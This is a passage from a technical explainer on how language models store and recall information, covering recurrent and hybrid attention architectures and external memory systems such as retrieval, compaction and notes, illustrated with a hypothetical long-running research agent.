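The illustrative model has 3,840 of these matrices, so 128 is not a limit on the number of facts that the whole model can hold. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit that applies to any fixed state, whatever its design. If two different texts leave a network in the same state, the network will continue both in the same way, so it can't copy both correctly. A state of b bits can tell apart at most 2^b texts. For L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of D, the chance of a perfect copy is therefore at most

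2^b / D^L

They calculate that a thousand 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, the illustrative model's 126 MB could hold about 64 million random tokens, one fifty-sixth of Alex's project. The figure is higher for real text, which is easier to compress than random tokens. But this is an upper limit, and trained models hold far less.

### Copying and recall in experiments

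Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. An LSTM, which they could train only at 40 million parameters, didn't learn the task at all with that number of examples.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to copy strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The recurrent models' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while a transformer with a suitable method of marking positions stayed nearly perfect throughout. The transformer seemed to copy by finding where the last few letters had appeared earlier and reproducing the letter that followed them. Its accuracy dropped when the researchers planted repeated runs of five or more letters,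 which make that lookup ambiguous.

They also gave pretrained language models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models were generally slightly better than transformers of the same size at predicting text, so good average prediction evidently doesn't guarantee exact recall.

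The order of the material also matters. In another task, the model had to find a short run of tokens in a longer text and output what followed it. Recurrent models did poorly beyond their training length when the text came first, but generalised perfectly when the run came first, because they could scan the text for it and ignore everything else. Research often comes in the unfavourable order, with an observation made months before the question it helps to answer.

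Newer recurrent models still have trouble with exact recall. On two tests of extracting details from documents, the basic Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and 23.4 per cent, against 48.9 and 58.4 for the transformer. It came closer on trivia questions, with 64.5 against 67.5. But on inputs twice as long as those used in training, the transformer's score on the easiest hidden-item test fell from 100 to 0, while Mamba-3 scored 88.2. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the transformer's rotary position embedding may be the cause.

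*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) measured the gap on 16 million tokens of ordinary text held back from training. It looked at rare pairs of tokens that had already appeared in the text. When the first mention was at least 512 tokens back and the preceding token gave an exact cue, four fixed-state models had losses 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than softmax attention, so on average they gave the correct token about 43 to 59 per cent of the probability that softmax attention gave it.

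Some of the gap comes from training and small design details. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) found that a short convolution, which blends each token with its immediate neighbours, raised recall accuracy by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models could recall 32 pairs but fell to chance when they had to find 4 among distractors, so capacity can't explain that failure. A training schedule based on distance raised the same architecture's accuracy from 0.021 to 1.000.

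Even with such fixes, the size of the state limits recall. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) found that a gated linear-attention model recalled pairs better as its state grew, and needed a larger state to store more of them. Full softmax attention scored at least 0.999 in every setting.

### Keeping up with changes

Recurrent models should have the advantage in state tracking, because the state is usually small. One bit is enough to record whether a light switch is on or off, even after a thousand flips.

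*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested this with strings built from three kinds of instruction, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" changes nothing, and after "read" the model must give the bit from the most recent "write". In the training strings, 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore". The researchers then tested the models on strings with 98 per cent and strings with 10 per cent.

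A one-layer LSTM answered every "read" correctly in 100 out of 100 training runs. The transformers, trained on 20 times as much data, still made occasional, unpredictable errors, both when the last "write" was far away and when it was close but surrounded by others. A two-layer transformer can represent a correct solution, so the errors came from what the models learned. Liu and colleagues cut the errors by a factor of ten by training the transformers to concentrate their attention on fewer tokens, but nothing they tried eliminated the errors. They add that recurrent models might also fail over extremely long gaps.

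### A limit that both families share

Many recurrent designs can't exploit their natural advantage in state tracking. One example of state tracking is following five cups in a row through a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges all five. Seven bits are enough to store the current arrangement, since only 120 are possible. But the order of the moves matters, so counting how often each move occurred isn't enough to determine the arrangement.

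Theorists classify such problems by the circuits that can solve them. The class TC⁰ contains problems that circuits with a fixed number of stages can solve, however long the input. In NC¹, the number of stages may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹. A transformer of fixed depth that writes no intermediate reasoning can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that such a transformer therefore can't solve the five-cup problem at every length unless the two classes are the same. Theorists think this is unlikely but haven't disproved it.

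*M²RNN* (2026) notes that the limit also covers linear state-space models whose transition matrices are diagonal or don't depend on the input. The first Mamba and Mamba-2 both have diagonal matrices, which multiply each number in the state separately. Multiplying by 2 and then 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 3 and then 2, so diagonal matrices represent moves poorly when their order matters. A single layer of a nonlinear recurrent network can solve the five-cup problem, according to *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026). But nonlinear networks, like the LSTM, have to be trained sequentially, which is slow.

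### Parity and negative eigenvalues

Some linear models fail even at parity, the task of determining whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Parity is within TC⁰, so the shared limit doesn't explain this failure. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the eigenvalues of the matrix that multiplies a layer's state, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches or flips particular directions. Most linear models restrict these eigenvalues to between 0 and 1. Parity requires the state to alternate with each 1, but in such a model a long run of 1s pushes the state steadily in one direction until rounding makes successive states identical.

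Allowing a factor of −1 solves the problem. Let the state be one number h that starts at 0, and let

- h(t) = h(t−1) when the input is 0;
- h(t) = 1 − h(t−1) when the input is 1.

For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the state goes 1, 0, 0, 1, and the final 1 is correct because the input has three 1s. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) stresses that the factor must also depend on the input. A constant −1 would flip the state on the 0s too.

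The change takes almost no extra computation. In Mamba, it replaces each factor s with 2s − 1, and in DeltaNet it doubles β. Grazzi and colleagues trained models on strings of 3 to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the change raised Mamba's best score from 0 to 1 and DeltaNet's from 0.017 to 1. A transformer scored 0.022.

A model can count in threes by rotating its state by 120 degrees, because three rotations return the state to where it began. A flip alone can't do this. Mamba-3 uses rotations whose angle depends on the input, and it scored 100 per cent on parity, compared with 0.9 per cent for Mamba-2.

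The wider range of eigenvalues lets DeltaNet swap two objects in a single update. With this range, one layer learned to track five objects through long series of swaps. When each step could rearrange all five objects arbitrarily, every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30, even though the training sequences had 32 steps. A five-layer DeltaNet did better when each rearrangement was spread over four tokens, and tracked the objects through about 50 rearrangements.

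In language modelling, the modified models performed about as well as the originals, and DeltaNet got better at predicting code and mathematics. It isn't clear how much we can learn from the proofs about large trained models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls this question a central challenge for the field. Research also involves states that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a reagent has gone bad. Standard linear recurrent models struggle to reason about uncertainty, according to work cited in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026).

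### Running out of layers

Mozer and colleagues attribute the transformer's difficulty to where information sits in the network. To compute the state s(t), a layer needs s(t−1) and the new token. Only layers above the one that produced s(t−1) can use it, so s(t) ends up in a higher layer. Each update moves the state up at least one layer, until there are no layers left.

In the paper's example, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash first interpreted this as a river bank and recommended footwear for it. When asked whether there would be an ATM there, it replied that this was highly likely. In the paper's illustration, the model identifies the bank as a river bank at about the sixth layer, so the first five layers can't use that conclusion when they process later words, and they rely on the usual association between banks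 and ATMs. The paper acknowledges that newer models make this mistake much less often.

Transformers can often avoid the climb by combining updates in pairs. For parity, the first layer computes the parity of each pair of bits, the second computes that of each group of four, and so on. About 20 layers would cover a million tokens, and 32 would cover all 3.6 billion tokens of Alex's project, if a context window could hold them. This depth is not unusual for a large model. But as Mozer and colleagues point out, the proof that a logarithmic number of layers is enough shows only that a solution exists, and training may not find it. The proof also applies only to certain classes of problem, and some update functions are harder to combine.

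They conclude that tracking an arbitrary state indefinitely requires training that is at least partly sequential. This would bring back some of the slowness that made developers abandon the LSTM. They suggest training a normal transformer first and adding recurrence only late in training, or updating the state once per sentence instead of once per token. Another option is to mix attention with recurrent layers, as several companies now do in released models.

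The main reply to Mozer and colleagues is that a transformer can write its state down. When it writes "the number is now odd", those words go back in at the first layer, so the next update can use every layer again. Mozer and colleagues accept that chain of thought lets transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't, but object that it wastes computation and fills the context window with things that people keep track of without thinking. At the 29.4 milliseconds per token that Batista and colleagues measured on a small model, writing a one-token running total for each of a million tokens would take about eight hours. Written reasoning does have the advantage that overseers can read it, unlike a state stored as a matrix of numbers.

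Writing the state down doesn't ensure that the model uses it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". It chose 42 in its written reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. When the next guess was 42, it answered "lower" again.

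## Hybrids: combining attention and recurrence in one model

A hybrid model has both kinds of memory. Most of its layers either carry a fixed-size state forward or attend only to a short window of recent tokens, and these layers maintain a running summary. The rest use full attention over the whole context to look up exact details. If the recurrent layers lose the strange instrument reading from day 3, a full-attention layer can still find it on day 110, as long as the context window reaches back that far.

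### One block, layer by layer

A common pattern repeats a block of four layers, three with linear attention and one with full attention. Suppose Alex's notes turn to sample 12 and, several pages later, give a reading of 37 without repeating the sample's name. The block could handle this as follows:

1. The three linear layers update their states when they read "37". They also add information from those states to the token's vector, such as the fact that the notes are still about sample 12.
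2. The full-attention layer computes a key from this richer vector, so the key it stores can represent something like "reading for sample 12".
3. When a question about sample 12 comes up much later, its query matches that key, and the layer copies the stored value into the current token's vector.
4. The linear layers in the next block can write the retrieved reading into their own states.

An ordinary transformer can do the same by looking up the sample's name, but then every layer has to keep a full cache.

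Only the full-attention layers need a cache that grows with the length of the context. The illustrative model has 60 layers, so this pattern leaves 15 of them with full attention. Each token then takes 2 × 15 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 61,440 bytes of cache, and a million tokens take 61 GB instead of 246 GB. The states of the 45 linear layers add 94 MB at any length, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the total at a million tokens.

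For a given length, the hybrid cuts both the cache and the number of comparisons by a constant factor of four. It can therefore hold a context four times as long in the same cache memory. It can read a prompt only twice as long with the same number of comparisons, because comparisons still grow with the square of the length. The cache for Alex's whole project would shrink from 885 TB to 221 TB.

The remaining full-attention layers also determine how fast the model generates tokens. For each new token at the end of a million-token context, they read 61 GB of cache, while the linear layers read 94 MB of state. The timings Batista and colleagues measured on a smaller hybrid are consistent with this.

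### How far back the summary reaches

The running summary is mostly short-term. Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses Kimi Delta Attention in 20 of its 27 layers. This is a relative of Gated DeltaNet in which each channel of the state has its own forget rate. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) reports the channels' time constants, the number of tokens after which about 37 per cent of the content remains. The median is about one token, and 95 per cent of channels are below roughly 180 tokens. Only about one channel in 2,000 has a time constant of more than a million tokens.

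A few long-lived channels may still be enough to carry a slowly changing fact, such as which experiment is running. But almost everything else the model needs from further back has to come through the full-attention layers.

Because recurrent layers process tokens in order, the full-attention layers can do without rotary position embedding, which causes trouble beyond the trained length. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, removed it from the attention layers and used it in the recurrent ones. They also multiplied the attention scores at position t by

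s(t) = log(t + a) / log(a)

where a is a constant chosen after training. This counteracts the dilution of attention in long texts. If a is 1,000, the factor is 2 at a million tokens. The lead of 6.9 that a token needs to keep half the weight among a thousand irrelevant ones then becomes 13.8, which is what it needs among a million.

Position encoding also explains some of the hybrids' advantage in quality. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained several designs with 376 million to 1 billion parameters. Within the training length of 4,000 tokens, the hybrids predicted text better than a transformer that used rotary embedding throughout. A full-attention model that used rotary embedding in only part of the network also beat that transformer, which suggests that some of the improvement does not come from recurrence.

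They also varied the proportions, and in the model with full attention throughout, a 3:1 ratio of attention with rotary embedding to attention without it usually worked best. A larger share without it made the model worse on texts longer than the trained length. Their explanation is that attention without position information is good at finding relevant tokens but spreads its weight widely, so most of the attention needs to be more local to reduce the noise.

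### What developers have released

Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, compiled an inventory of 59 model releases from 14 model lines, up to 22 September 2026. One release didn't disclose enough to classify. Of the other 58, they count 32 with a single kind of attention and 26 hybrids. Their definition of a hybrid is broad, and includes models that mix several forms of attention without any recurrence. Sorting their records by design gives these counts:

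| Design | 2022–23 | 2024–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Only sparse or sliding-window attention | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Recurrent layers with some form of attention | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Local attention with full attention | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Other mixtures of attention | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Recurrent layers appear in a third of the 2026 records, and no model in the inventory relies on recurrence alone. The sample is small and hand-picked, though, and six of the nine recurrent hybrids from 2026 come from Alibaba's Qwen line.

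The survey also compares 11 of the strongest open-weight models. Five combine recurrent layers with attention, one combines sliding windows with full attention, three mix sparse, compressed or dense attention, and two use a single kind. All 11 keep some way of looking up stored tokens. Tan and colleagues caution that the comparison shows which designs strong models use but can't show that any of them improves performance.

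One of the 11, K2-Horizon-375B, uses full attention in every layer. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), its developers' report, it ranked first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and tool use at its release. Its main gap was in expert-level scientific reasoning. A model evidently doesn't need a hybrid design to score highly on such tests, although a hybrid design may make high scores cheaper to achieve.

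The proportions vary a good deal between released models. The last column of the table below gives the size of the growing part of the cache as a share of its size if every layer used full attention.

| Model | Cheaper layers | Other attention layers | Growing cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear 48B | 20 recurrent | 7 | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 recurrent | 16 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 18 sliding-window | 18 | 50% |
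| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 60 sliding-window | 10 | 14% |

Google's Gemma 4 uses four or five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer, so the part of its cache that grows with the sequence is 20 or 17 per cent of the size it would be if every layer used full attention.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, keeps the ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer, but its attention layers store compressed latent vectors. With latent vectors of 512 numbers, the illustrative model would need 15 × 512 × 2 = 15,360 bytes per token, or 15 GB for a million tokens, a sixteenth of the original cache. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, both from August, replace the remaining full attention with sparse attention.

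These designs are all publicly documented. Closed laboratories seldom disclose theirs, and the inventory has no record for GPT-6 Astra, Claude or Gemini, so it is unclear whether the models most relevant to forecasts about transformative AI are hybrids.

### MiniMax changes its mind

The Chinese company MiniMax tried recurrence early and then gave it up. Its MiniMax-01 and M1 models of 2025 used seven linear-attention layers for each layer of full attention, but M2 returned to full attention in every layer. Other things being equal, this makes the growing cache eight times larger, so the company presumably expected enough improvement to justify the extra memory.

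MiniMax's next model, M3, again reduced the compute required without bringing recurrence back. Of its 60 layers, 3 use dense attention and 57 use sparse attention. This suggests that MiniMax was unhappy with the recurrent layers, or with having so few full-attention layers for exact lookup. It's weak evidence against hybrids in general, because M1 kept one full-attention layer in eight, whereas Kimi and Qwen keep about one in four.

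### Sliding windows against linear attention

Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*. They took trained transformers with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and, without further training, restricted each token's attention to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the restricted models kept 99 per cent of the original average score. The best set of models that other researchers had converted to linear attention kept 99.1 per cent, after training on 350 to 700 million tokens.

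The drop was larger than average on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where the restricted models kept only 93 per cent of their score. The restricted and original versions of the QwQ-32B model have identical scores on all six tests, although every other model in the comparison lost several points on MMLU. The window may not have been active in the QwQ-32B run.

A model that can attend to only 64 tokens at a time still scores 99 per cent of the original model's average, so the tests can't require much memory. The same window fails on tasks that involve writing longer answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.6 per cent to zero. It scored 41.7 per cent with a 512-token window, and the better of its two linear versions scored 29.6 per cent.

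Window attention also did better at finding a hidden item in a text of 4,000 tokens, but both methods did badly. With a window of 128 tokens, window attention scored between 9 and 17 per cent on three versions of the task. LoLCATs, a conversion that combines linear attention with a window of the same size, scored between 0 and 4 per cent.

The comparison uses the same base models for both methods but doesn't match their training. The windowed models keep their original weights and attention, while the linear ones had to learn a new mechanism from a small amount of data. The comparison also excludes models that keep some full-attention layers, such as Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues accept that linear attention can approach or match windowed attention after extensive training. They show that converting a model to purely linear attention with little training is a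 worse choice than using windowed attention.

Liu, He and Qiu tested models much closer to the hybrids that companies release. They trained sliding-window and linear-attention hybrids from scratch on the same data, with three sliding-window or linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The sliding-window hybrids handled longer texts better after training on texts of 4,000 tokens, but the linear-attention hybrids did better after further training at 32,000 tokens.

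They attribute the reversal to a "short-context learning trap" in the sliding-window hybrids, and found that enlarging the window during the longer training helped. They also improved the linear hybrids by limiting how far back the linear layers could reach. On the simplest hidden-item test, this version found every item in texts of 64,000 tokens, 16 times the original training length.

For a long research project, the results after long training matter more, and these favour linear attention. But the main models had at most a billion parameters, and the tests were far shorter than a million tokens. Neither study tested the models on extended work with tools.

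### Converting a trained transformer

Training a large hybrid from scratch is too expensive for most academic groups, so researchers convert existing transformers. The usual technique is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. Chen and colleagues' method, HALO, converts models from the Qwen3 series like this:

1. Build a recurrent layer for each attention layer, starting from the attention layer's own query, key, value and output weights.
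2. Train each recurrent layer separately to imitate the output of the attention layer it came from.
3. Replace one attention layer at a time, and measure how much the model loses in recall and in common-sense reasoning.
4. Keep full attention in the quarter of layers where it matters most for recall, and use the recurrent replacements elsewhere.
5. Train the whole hybrid to match the original model's next-token probabilities, using a billion tokens, and then train it on longer texts for another billion.

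The score that decides which layers to keep is

importance = (R* − R) / (C* − C + ε)

where R and C are the model's recall and common-sense scores with that layer replaced, R* and C* are the best such scores across all layers, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose replacing one layer leaves recall 0.30 below the best result and common sense 0.01 below. Its importance is about 30, so it would probably keep full attention. A layer with losses of 0.02 and 0.05 scores 0.4 and would probably become recurrent.

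The whole conversion takes 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01 per cent of the original training data. Chen and colleagues report that the hybrids perform about as well as the original models. With a context of a million tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter original ran out of GPU memory, but the hybrid could still generate text.

Scoring layers one at a time can be misleading because two layers may do the same job. Replacing either one then seems harmless, even though the model can't do that job if both are replaced. Testing every combination isn't feasible, since there are about 53 trillion ways to choose 15 layers out of 60.

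Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, therefore adjusted all the layers together. They ran the attention and linear versions of each layer side by side and mixed their outputs:

output = α · (full attention) + (1 − α) · (linear attention)

Training on hidden passkeys then set α for all layers at once, with a small penalty for using full attention. The layers with the highest α kept full attention. Selecting these layers took 20 million tokens, compared with 234 million for HALO.

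A real hybrid must use one version of each layer, however, so a mixture may score better during selection than the final hybrid does. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead sampled complete hybrids and let their weights adapt during selection. This raised the average on RULER, a set of long-context tests, by 2.42 points with the same number of full-attention layers. The placement of those layers evidently affects recall even when their ratio to the other layers is fixed.

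Conversion harms recall most. Chen and colleagues found that earlier hybrids performed about as well as their teacher models on short tests but much worse on long ones. Among the conversion methods compared by Batista and colleagues, HALO was tested on the longest inputs, at 256,000 tokens, but on models of at most 8 billion parameters. LoLCATs has been applied to a model with 405 billion parameters, but its only long-context test used an 8-billion-parameter model and 8,000 tokens. That model failed to retrieve a passkey unless its conversion had included training on that task.

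### What hybrids do for memory

Of the five tests of a reliable memory, hybrids most clearly improve capacity, because the same hardware can hold a longer context. Exactness still depends on the remaining full-attention layers. Enough of these layers in the right places can preserve it, but they still have trouble with near-duplicates and distant text.

Hybrids may make it somewhat easier to correct an outdated fact, because their recurrent layers can overwrite it. But the attention cache still holds the old version, so the model has to learn which version to use.

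Choosing what to remember is less risky within the window, since the attention layers can make up for some of what the recurrent layers forget. An experimental design called LoLA goes further by checking each token as it leaves the recent window. If the recurrent state can't reproduce the token well, LoLA stores it in a separate entry. An unusual instrument reading might be kept this way because it is hard to compress, even though nothing yet indicates that it will matter on day 110.

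Hybrids don't make memory last longer, because the cache and the recurrent state both belong to one context and the model starts the next one without either. An operator could save them to disk and let Alex resume the same project later, but a fresh copy of Alex working on a different project would still lack the lessons of the first.

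## Memory outside the model: notes, summaries and databases

When a project outlasts the context window, the agent needs external memory, which is any record that a system writes outside the network and later reads back, such as a page of notes, a summary or a database. Cotra's Alex has two kinds, the database attached to its network and the documents on its computer. The main difficulty now is getting the right few lines back into the context window when they matter, since disk space is cheap and a file lasts until someone deletes it.

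Storing a fact outside the model and using it later takes six steps. The system decides what to store, writes it, indexes it for search, retrieves it, places it in the context, and revises or deletes it when it goes out of date. An error at any step can lose the fact.

### Deciding what to write

The simplest policy is to keep everything. A program cuts the history into passages, such as single messages, and stores them word for word. When a question comes in, the program searches the passages and adds the best matches to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Storing everything this way loses no information, but the search then has to handle near-duplicates, as attention does.

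Many memory systems instead have a language model rewrite the history as it arrives. Mem0 extracts short facts, MemoryBank summarises each session, and A-Mem writes notes with keywords and links them to similar notes. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information six such systems lose. They used an answer key to find the messages that supported each answer, traced them to the entries each system had made from them, and gave a model exactly those entries. This involved no search, so any shortfall against the original messages must come from the rewriting, and better search could not fix it. MemoryBank and A-Mem came close to the original messages, while the other four, including Mem0, scored substantially lower.

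Rewriting can also be slow. A-Mem took 215 minutes and 2.7 million tokens to process a single conversation of roughly 115,000 tokens.

The format matters too. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted two kinds of memory in simulated work histories, with 20 scenarios for each. In the first, the user mentions a rule once in passing, such as that every public web service must limit how often people can call it. In the second, the user never states a procedure but follows the same steps in four past incidents. The final request is an ordinary task that doesn't mention the rule or the procedure.

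LangMem, which stores separate facts, applied the stated rule in 80 per cent of scenarios but followed only 55 per cent of the steps in the unstated procedure. BRIDGE, a deliberately simple system that the researchers built, stores a summary of each block of conversation next to the original text. It applied the rule in 35 per cent of scenarios and followed 88 per cent of the steps. LangMem's lead on rules disappeared when the history also contained similar topics, as a real project's history always would. Much of a laboratory's knowledge is probably unstated, such as the practice of always running a blank before a sample.

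### Indexing and retrieval

An index makes stored text searchable. A keyword index matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. A vector index uses a small network, called an embedding model, to turn each passage into a vector, and a search returns the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's. Keyword search is good for finding a sample number, while vector search is more likely to connect a question about an inactive enzyme with a note about a broken freezer.

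BRIDGE uses both indexes and combines the two rankings with the formula

score = 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are a passage's positions in the keyword and vector rankings. A passage that comes first by keywords but 40th by vectors scores 0.0264, and one that comes tenth in both scores 0.0286. The formula favours passages that do fairly well on both, so an exact match on a sample number can end up below several vaguely relevant notes.

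*Generative Agents*, an influential experiment from 2023, used a different score. It gave 25 simulated townspeople a running list of observations, and ranked each one by

score = recency + importance + relevance

with each part scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency falls exponentially with the time since the character last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating that a language model gives when it stores the observation, and relevance is the similarity between vectors.

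This works reasonably well for a townsperson's day but badly for Alex's instrument reading. By day 110, the reading from day 3 has a recency of about 0. It looked like noise at the time, so suppose its importance is 0.1. Even with a relevance of 0.9, it scores 1.0. A note from yesterday with a recency of 0.9, an importance of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.3 scores 1.7 and ranks higher.

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) traced a retrieval failure. A user with 45 past conversations asked how many different doctors they had visited. The answer was three, and the evidence was in three of the conversations. A basic vector search retrieved ten conversations but none of those three, and the model replied that there was no record of any doctor's visit. With a wider search, the model received 16 conversations, including all three, and answered correctly. To do so, it also had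 to recognise that two mentions of a Dr Patel referred to the same person and ignore a colonoscopy that the user had only considered.

Questions that need several facts are harder to answer because the system must retrieve all of them. Suppose a question needs five facts, and the system retrieves each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It then retrieves all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. To retrieve all five 95 per cent of the time, it would need to retrieve each one about 99 per cent of the time.

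Fetching more passages helps up to a point. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) got better answers when they raised the number of passages from 5 to 15, but slightly worse ones at 20, probably because of the extra irrelevant text. Search quality can matter as much as any other part of the system. When Zhou and colleagues switched to a stronger embedding model, accuracy with unprocessed messages rose by 14.8 percentage points. With the weaker model, a memory system called LightMem had been slightly more accurate than unprocessed messages.

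### Using and correcting what comes back

A model can fail to use the right passage even when it is in the context. BRIDGE retrieved the stated rule in all 20 scenarios and failed to apply it in 13. In 12 of those 13, the rule was in the context in its original wording, as one remark among many. Liu and colleagues then added a step that picks out standing instructions from the retrieved notes and puts them at the top. In a fresh run, this raised the success rate from 52.6 to 94.7 per cent, without any change to the store or the search.

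The order of retrieved passages also matters. Two temperature readings, for example, are of little use for finding the current temperature if nothing shows which came later. BRIDGE sorts the passages it retrieves by date, and without the sorting its score on questions about updated facts fell by 7.7 points.

The last step is to revise or delete stored memories. Mem0 compares each new fact with similar stored ones, then adds, updates or deletes an entry. Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of people and things, records the period when each fact was true. The benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) requires answers that combine information from several sessions and avoid memories that are no longer valid.

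In one comparison by Zhou and colleagues, searching the unprocessed messages scored 88.9 per cent on questions about updated facts, and the best of the six memory systems scored 79.2 per cent, although a system that maintains its facts should in principle do well on such questions. Deleting an old fact can also destroy information that a later question needs, such as what the team believed in March.

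As with Cotra's database, conclusions based on an error remain in the notes unless each note lists its evidence and some process rechecks it. An attacker could also tamper with an editable record.

### Paging and compaction

MemGPT (2023) borrowed an idea from operating systems, which keep the data in use in fast memory and move the rest to disk. Its context window contains fixed instructions, a small notepad that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the window is nearly full, the program warns the model, which can save information to the notepad or to a searchable archive. The program then replaces the oldest messages and the previous summary with a new summary of both. The full messages go into a database, which the model can search to bring them back into the window.

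Compaction is the summarising half of this procedure. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both compact automatically as a conversation grows. Instructions that should outlast a session go in a plain text file that the program reads when it starts, named CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex.

LIGHT, a memory system that Tavakoli and colleagues built, compacts its notes repeatedly. After each exchange, a model adds the important points to a scratchpad. Whenever the scratchpad passes 30,000 tokens, another model shortens it to 15,000. An early detail therefore stays in the scratchpad only if every later round of shortening keeps it.

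If a detail survives each compaction with probability 0.9, it survives ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Even the reduced estimate of 36 million tokens for Alex's project would fill a one-million-token window 36 times, which lowers the probability to 0.9³⁶, or about 0.02. The complete record would fill the window 3,600 times, so a detail would need a 99.98 per cent chance of surviving each compaction to have an even chance of surviving them all.

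This calculation assumes that every detail faces the same risk each time, which probably overstates the risk for some details and understates it for others. Suppose nine details in ten look important and always survive, while the tenth looks trivial and is lost at the first compaction. The first-round survival rate is again 0.9, but after ten rounds 90 per cent of the details remain. Under this pattern the project goal and the main results would be safe, but the strange reading from day 3 would disappear almost at once.

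If the originals stay on disk, the agent can recover what a summary left out, as long as the summary contains enough of a hint to prompt the agent to look. BRIDGE retrieves ten passages and shows the model three in their original wording and seven as summaries. When the researchers removed the original wording, accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said earlier fell by 30.2 points.

### A robot that keeps notes in words

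Robots face the same problem with video, which takes up far more room than text. MPost's *Physical Intelligence Introduces MEM Architecture To Give Robots The Memory* (2026) describes Multi-Scale Embodied Memory (MEM), a system built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A video encoder handles the last few seconds. For anything older, the robot writes short notes in ordinary language, such as "I placed the pot in the sink". At each step, the model chooses the next action and what to write down.

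With this memory, the robots could keep track of tasks lasting up to fifteen minutes, including cleaning an entire kitchen. They also stopped repeating mistakes. A robot without memory kept trying the same failed grip on a flat chopstick, while one with memory changed its grip and picked the chopstick up. Another robot pulled at a refrigerator door from one side, remembered that this hadn't worked, and tried the other side.

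MPost reports that robots with the memory did significantly better than versions without it, but gives no figures. Fifteen minutes is also about how long a one-million-token window would last Alex. Still, the notes are tiny compared with the video they replace, and a person can read them. Details they leave out, such as which way the pot's handle was pointing, are lost once the video encoder has moved past those frames.

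### Letting a model call itself

A model can also handle a long record by reading it in pieces. *Recursive Language Models* (Alex Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a program stores the full input as a variable in a coding environment, outside the main model's context. The main model writes code to inspect parts of the variable, search it or split it up. It can also send any piece to a fresh copy of a language model with a question, then use the answer.

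Reading all of Alex's 3.6 billion tokens this way would take 3,600 calls of a million tokens each. If each call returned 200 tokens, the answers would total 720,000 tokens, which would fit in one window. But one pass costs about $36,000 at the price quoted earlier for GPT-6 Astra, and the model might need a new pass for every question. In practice it would search first and read only the pieces most likely to be relevant, which brings back the risk of missing something.

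Splitting the text also makes some connections hard to find. If the freezer note is in one piece and the failed enzyme in another, no single call includes both. To connect them, the model has to mention the freezer note in its output for that piece, even though the note on its own has nothing to do with enzymes.

### Training a model to manage its memory

In most of these systems, a person wrote the instructions for what the model should save. Reinforcement learning can replace some of that guesswork by rewarding memory decisions that later lead to correct answers.

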